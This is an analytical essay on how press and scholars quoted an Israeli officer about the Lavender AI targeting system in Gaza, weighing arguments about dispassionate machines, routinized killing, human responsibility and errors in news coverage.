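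*Military AI and the Illusion of Authority* (Weirich, 2024), an article of 11 April by a philosophy instructor, quotes B.'s remark about a soldier who lost a friend but replaces the next sentence with an ellipsis. In that sentence, B. says that he too had lost people. Without it, he appears to distrust only other people's judgement.

The Week's *Have we entered the age of AI warfare?* replaces the soldier B. mentioned with a general contrast between statistics and "human emotion". It keeps B.'s argument but leaves out his reason for making it.

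On 27 September 2024 the London Review of Books printed "I have much more trust in a statistical mechanism", followed by "The machine did it coldly". It left out the rest of the first sentence, in which B. says whom he trusts less. Without that comparison he seems to prefer statistics to people in general, which suits an article about an army infatuated with big data. He therefore sounds devoted to his software in the London Review, although he sounds appalled in Bella Caledonia.

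The London Review also attributes the detail about 20-second approvals to "whistleblowers". That figure came from B., who defended the machine, so "whistleblower" describes him poorly.

Some academic readers will see the remark only as a headline in a citation. A footnote in *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (2026) cites the Guardian's story by its headline, which puts the words in quotation marks but does not name a speaker. The paper also quotes a June 2025 report by the United Nations Special Rapporteur on human rights in the Palestinian territories. The quoted passage names Lavender, the Gospel and Where's Daddy? but does not quote B.

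### A machine without anger

B.'s argument that a machine may be fairer because it feels nothing is older than Lavender. Ronald Arkin, a computing professor who designed software for battlefield robots, was associated with it by 2008, the year of Georgia Tech's *Can Robots Be More Ethical Than Soldiers?* In a paper, Arkin gives several reasons why armed robots might behave better than soldiers. They do not need to protect themselves, so they have no reason to shoot first and ask questions later. Their sensors may be better than human eyes, and engineers can build them "without emotions that cloud their judgment" or produce anger and frustration.

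Arkin was writing about robots that fight, and not all of this applies to an officer at a desk. B. was in no danger when he approved a target, so self-preservation hardly matters. The point about anger applies to him very well, since an officer with a list can act on his grief dozens of times a day. A bereaved officer will probably also tend to mistake civilians for militants, and nobody can inspect his reasons afterwards. Scoring software at least applies one standard to everyone, and if the standard is wrong, engineers can correct it for everyone at once.

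Calm protects civilians only if the rules are strict. Anger can affect who is counted as a militant and how many bystanders an officer is willing to kill. Lavender took over part of the first decision, but people still set the score at which it marked someone as a suspected militant. If commanders lowered that threshold from 80 to 70, a reluctant officer might balk at a man who scored 71, but the software would mark him just as it would a man who scored 95. Similarly, a calm officer who is allowed to kill 15 or 20 civilians can use the full allowance at every house.

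In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz (2023) quote Arkin's argument and use history to answer it. They accept that soldiers commit atrocities out of rage, but point out that some of the worst killing has been calm and systematic. They cite the philosopher Jonathan Glover, who thought "cold violence" should disturb us far more than rage.

Renic and Schwarz give the American "body count" in Vietnam as one example. Commanders measured success by enemy deaths, which gave troops a reason to kill as many suspected enemies as they could and to define "enemy" loosely. Renic and Schwarz write about weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, which Lavender did not do. The body count is closer to Lavender's case, since B. also describes superiors who shouted for more targets.

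In *On the AI-Driven Targeting System in Gaza*, an opinion piece for Israel National News, Amy Neustein (2026) defends Lavender on different grounds, arguing that human targeting has its own prejudices and errors. Neustein adds that Israel's allies wanted a quick end to the war while Hamas held hostages, and that without automation the army would have given up on individual targets and flattened whole areas.

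But the army could also have kept to its earlier rule of bombing only senior commanders at home. Individual targeting also did not spare Gaza's buildings. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) cites a UN satellite analysis which found that about 78 percent of all structures had been damaged or destroyed by July 2025.

B. may still be right that Lavender selected targets better than he would have in October 2023. But he offers no comparison, and the army checked only a sample of the machine's selections.

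### What became easier

Weirich treats B.'s praise as evidence against the practice he praised. On this reading, software separates people from the causes and consequences of what they do, which "dulls the conscience". The argument does not depend on B. having meant his remark as a confession, because someone can truthfully report that a machine made killing easier and see nothing wrong with it.

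Renic and Schwarz explain how this could happen using the work of the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who in 1973 identified three processes that weaken people's ordinary inhibitions against violence. Authorization means that a legitimate authority approves the act. Routinization breaks the work into procedures, so people have fewer decisions to make. Dehumanization means that people stop seeing the victims as fully human.

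B.'s 20-second check is close to a textbook case of routinization. He could correctly recognise a man's voice dozens of times a day without asking whether the man should die or who else was in the house. The score may also have served as a kind of authorization. Renic and Schwarz argue that operators defer to computers partly because operators rarely understand the calculation.

They also quote Barack Obama, who said of the American drone programme that "the machinery of it started becoming too easy" and that he had to impose reforms to remind people it was not target practice. Obama meant "easy" as a warning, whereas B. seems to offer "easier" as a point in the machine's favour.

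A veteran whom the London Review calls Avi similarly says that technology "always makes it feel like you are disconnected from violence". He helped to organise a 2014 letter in which 43 veterans of Unit 8200 refused to take part in actions against Palestinians. His comment was a reaction to reports about Lavender, so he is a better witness on intelligence work in general than on this system.

This reading holds only for soldiers who would have hesitated without the machine. The London Review also interviewed "David", a reservist whose surveillance unit became a targeting unit when the war began. It reports that soldiers celebrated strikes even when women and children died. Soldiers in that mood hardly needed a machine to quiet their doubts. But David also describes colleagues who were shocked and who "compartmentalise their moral feelings", and a cold procedure could have reduced their hesitation.

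Renic and Schwarz cite Cappuccio and colleagues, supporters of autonomous weapons who argue that these could spare soldiers the burden of killing and the lasting moral injury it can cause. That matters for the soldiers, but relieving them of the burden is dangerous if it was stopping some of them from approving strikes they should have refused.

### Who "did it"

B.'s sentence makes the machine the actor and leaves out the people who set its threshold. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, a follow-up published later in April 2024, objected to commentators who imagined weapons escaping their operators' control and "killing at whim". Zach Campbell, a surveillance researcher at Human Rights Watch, told the magazine that how people use these systems also matters, and that "those are human decisions". Jacobin's *Israel’s War Crimes in Gaza Show the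 Real Danger of AI* (2024) similarly calls the atrocities "100% man-made".

+972 Magazine's objection is fair, but its own original article encouraged the mistake. The title refers to an "AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree", and the opening attributes thousands of deaths to "the AI program's decisions".

Letting machines do the work was also a decision by the military. "Alon", an intelligence analyst who returned to his old base two days after the Hamas attack, told the London Review that the simplest thing for the military was to say "OK, we let the machines do it". He added that "they wanted to bomb as much as they could".

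Ben Daniel's essay, published in +972 on 30 November 2026, extends this argument to the cabinet. He relies on the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth's account of a meeting about 48 hours into the war. Herzi Halevi, then the chief of staff, reported that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000, and Halevi replied that the army did not have that many approved targets. "I don't care about targets," Netanyahu said, and told him to bring down buildings.

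The army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the 35 days to 10 November, or about 430 a day. The total was more than twice that of the whole 51-day war of 2014. Ben Daniel concludes that Israel's leaders intended what he calls a genocide, and that AI gave them the means to carry it out and made mass bombing look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions.

If the account of the meeting is accurate, it is good evidence that the pressure came from the top, but weaker evidence for Ben Daniel's claim that Israel could not have killed on this scale without AI. A prime minister who does not care about targets might have ordered the bombing without them, and air forces destroyed cities long before machine learning. The 15,000 targets also include buildings, so we can't tell from the total how many strikes began with a Lavender score. Ben Daniel's point about approval is more convincing,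 because Halevi's answer implies that the army felt it needed approved targets, and software could produce them quickly.

The technology writer Brian Merchant gives the software a smaller role. "The problem isn't with the AI," he told +972 for its follow-up, arguing that armies use AI to justify violence they already wanted to commit. His view implies that an army without Lavender would have found another pretext, while Ben Daniel's implies that it would have run short of targets it could approve and that some families might have survived.

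### Errors in the coverage

The 37,000 figure is the number of people Lavender had marked at the list's peak, not the number Israel attacked or killed, but some retellings blurred this distinction. The headline of Firstpost's *Gaza Conflict* says Israel used AI "to strike thousands of Hamas targets", although the article correctly describes 37,000 *possible* targets. IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets* embeds a Quds News Network post that says Israel used Lavender "to target over 37,000 individuals". "Target" can mean putting someone on a list or firing at them, and a reader could easily assume the second.

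Other writers described Lavender as carrying out the strikes. Dawn's *Gaza and AI warfare* (2025) describes a family's death in October 2024 as the work of an algorithm "flagging the location as a threat, and triggering death from the sky". A commenter quoted by Bella Caledonia says that Lavender uses drones with facial recognition and "orchestrates targeted bombings". Lavender scored people, not locations, and officers and pilots carried out the later steps, even if the officers checked little. *Stop Saying "AI"* classifies it as a decision-support system that nominates targets. Abraham published his sources' accounts six months before October 2024, so they could not have described a strike that month.

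News reports differed most on what Israel had conceded. UPI (2024) reported on 7 April that Israel had "defended its use of Lavender, an artificial intelligence software", which sounds like an admission. But the spokesman it quoted, Nadav Shoshani, was repeating the military's denial. He defended Lavender as a "mere database" and did not accept the officers' account of it. UPI also said the Guardian "confirmed" +972's report, although both outlets relied on the same interviews.

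Four days earlier, The Washington Times (2024) had more accurately described Israel as "aggressively disputing" the allegations. It also quotes posts by another military spokesman, who said that no Hamas member was "automatically approved for attack" with 15 to 20 expected casualties. Officers could still have approved such strikes one at a time, since he denied only automatic approval.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) wrote that the military had confirmed using AI to guide its tactics, and that the military differed sharply with +972 on human involvement. The disagreement was wider, because the military also denied having any AI system that identifies militants. Nover's *Israel's lethal AI* makes the narrower and safer claim that the military did not deny Lavender's existence. An essay in Tech Policy Press leaves open whether the officers' account is a revelation or a "terrifying fictional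 illustration".

Some of the system's defenders concede more than the military does. In September 2026, Neustein wrote that Lavender turned masses of intelligence into "actionable targets" and called this a necessity of the war.
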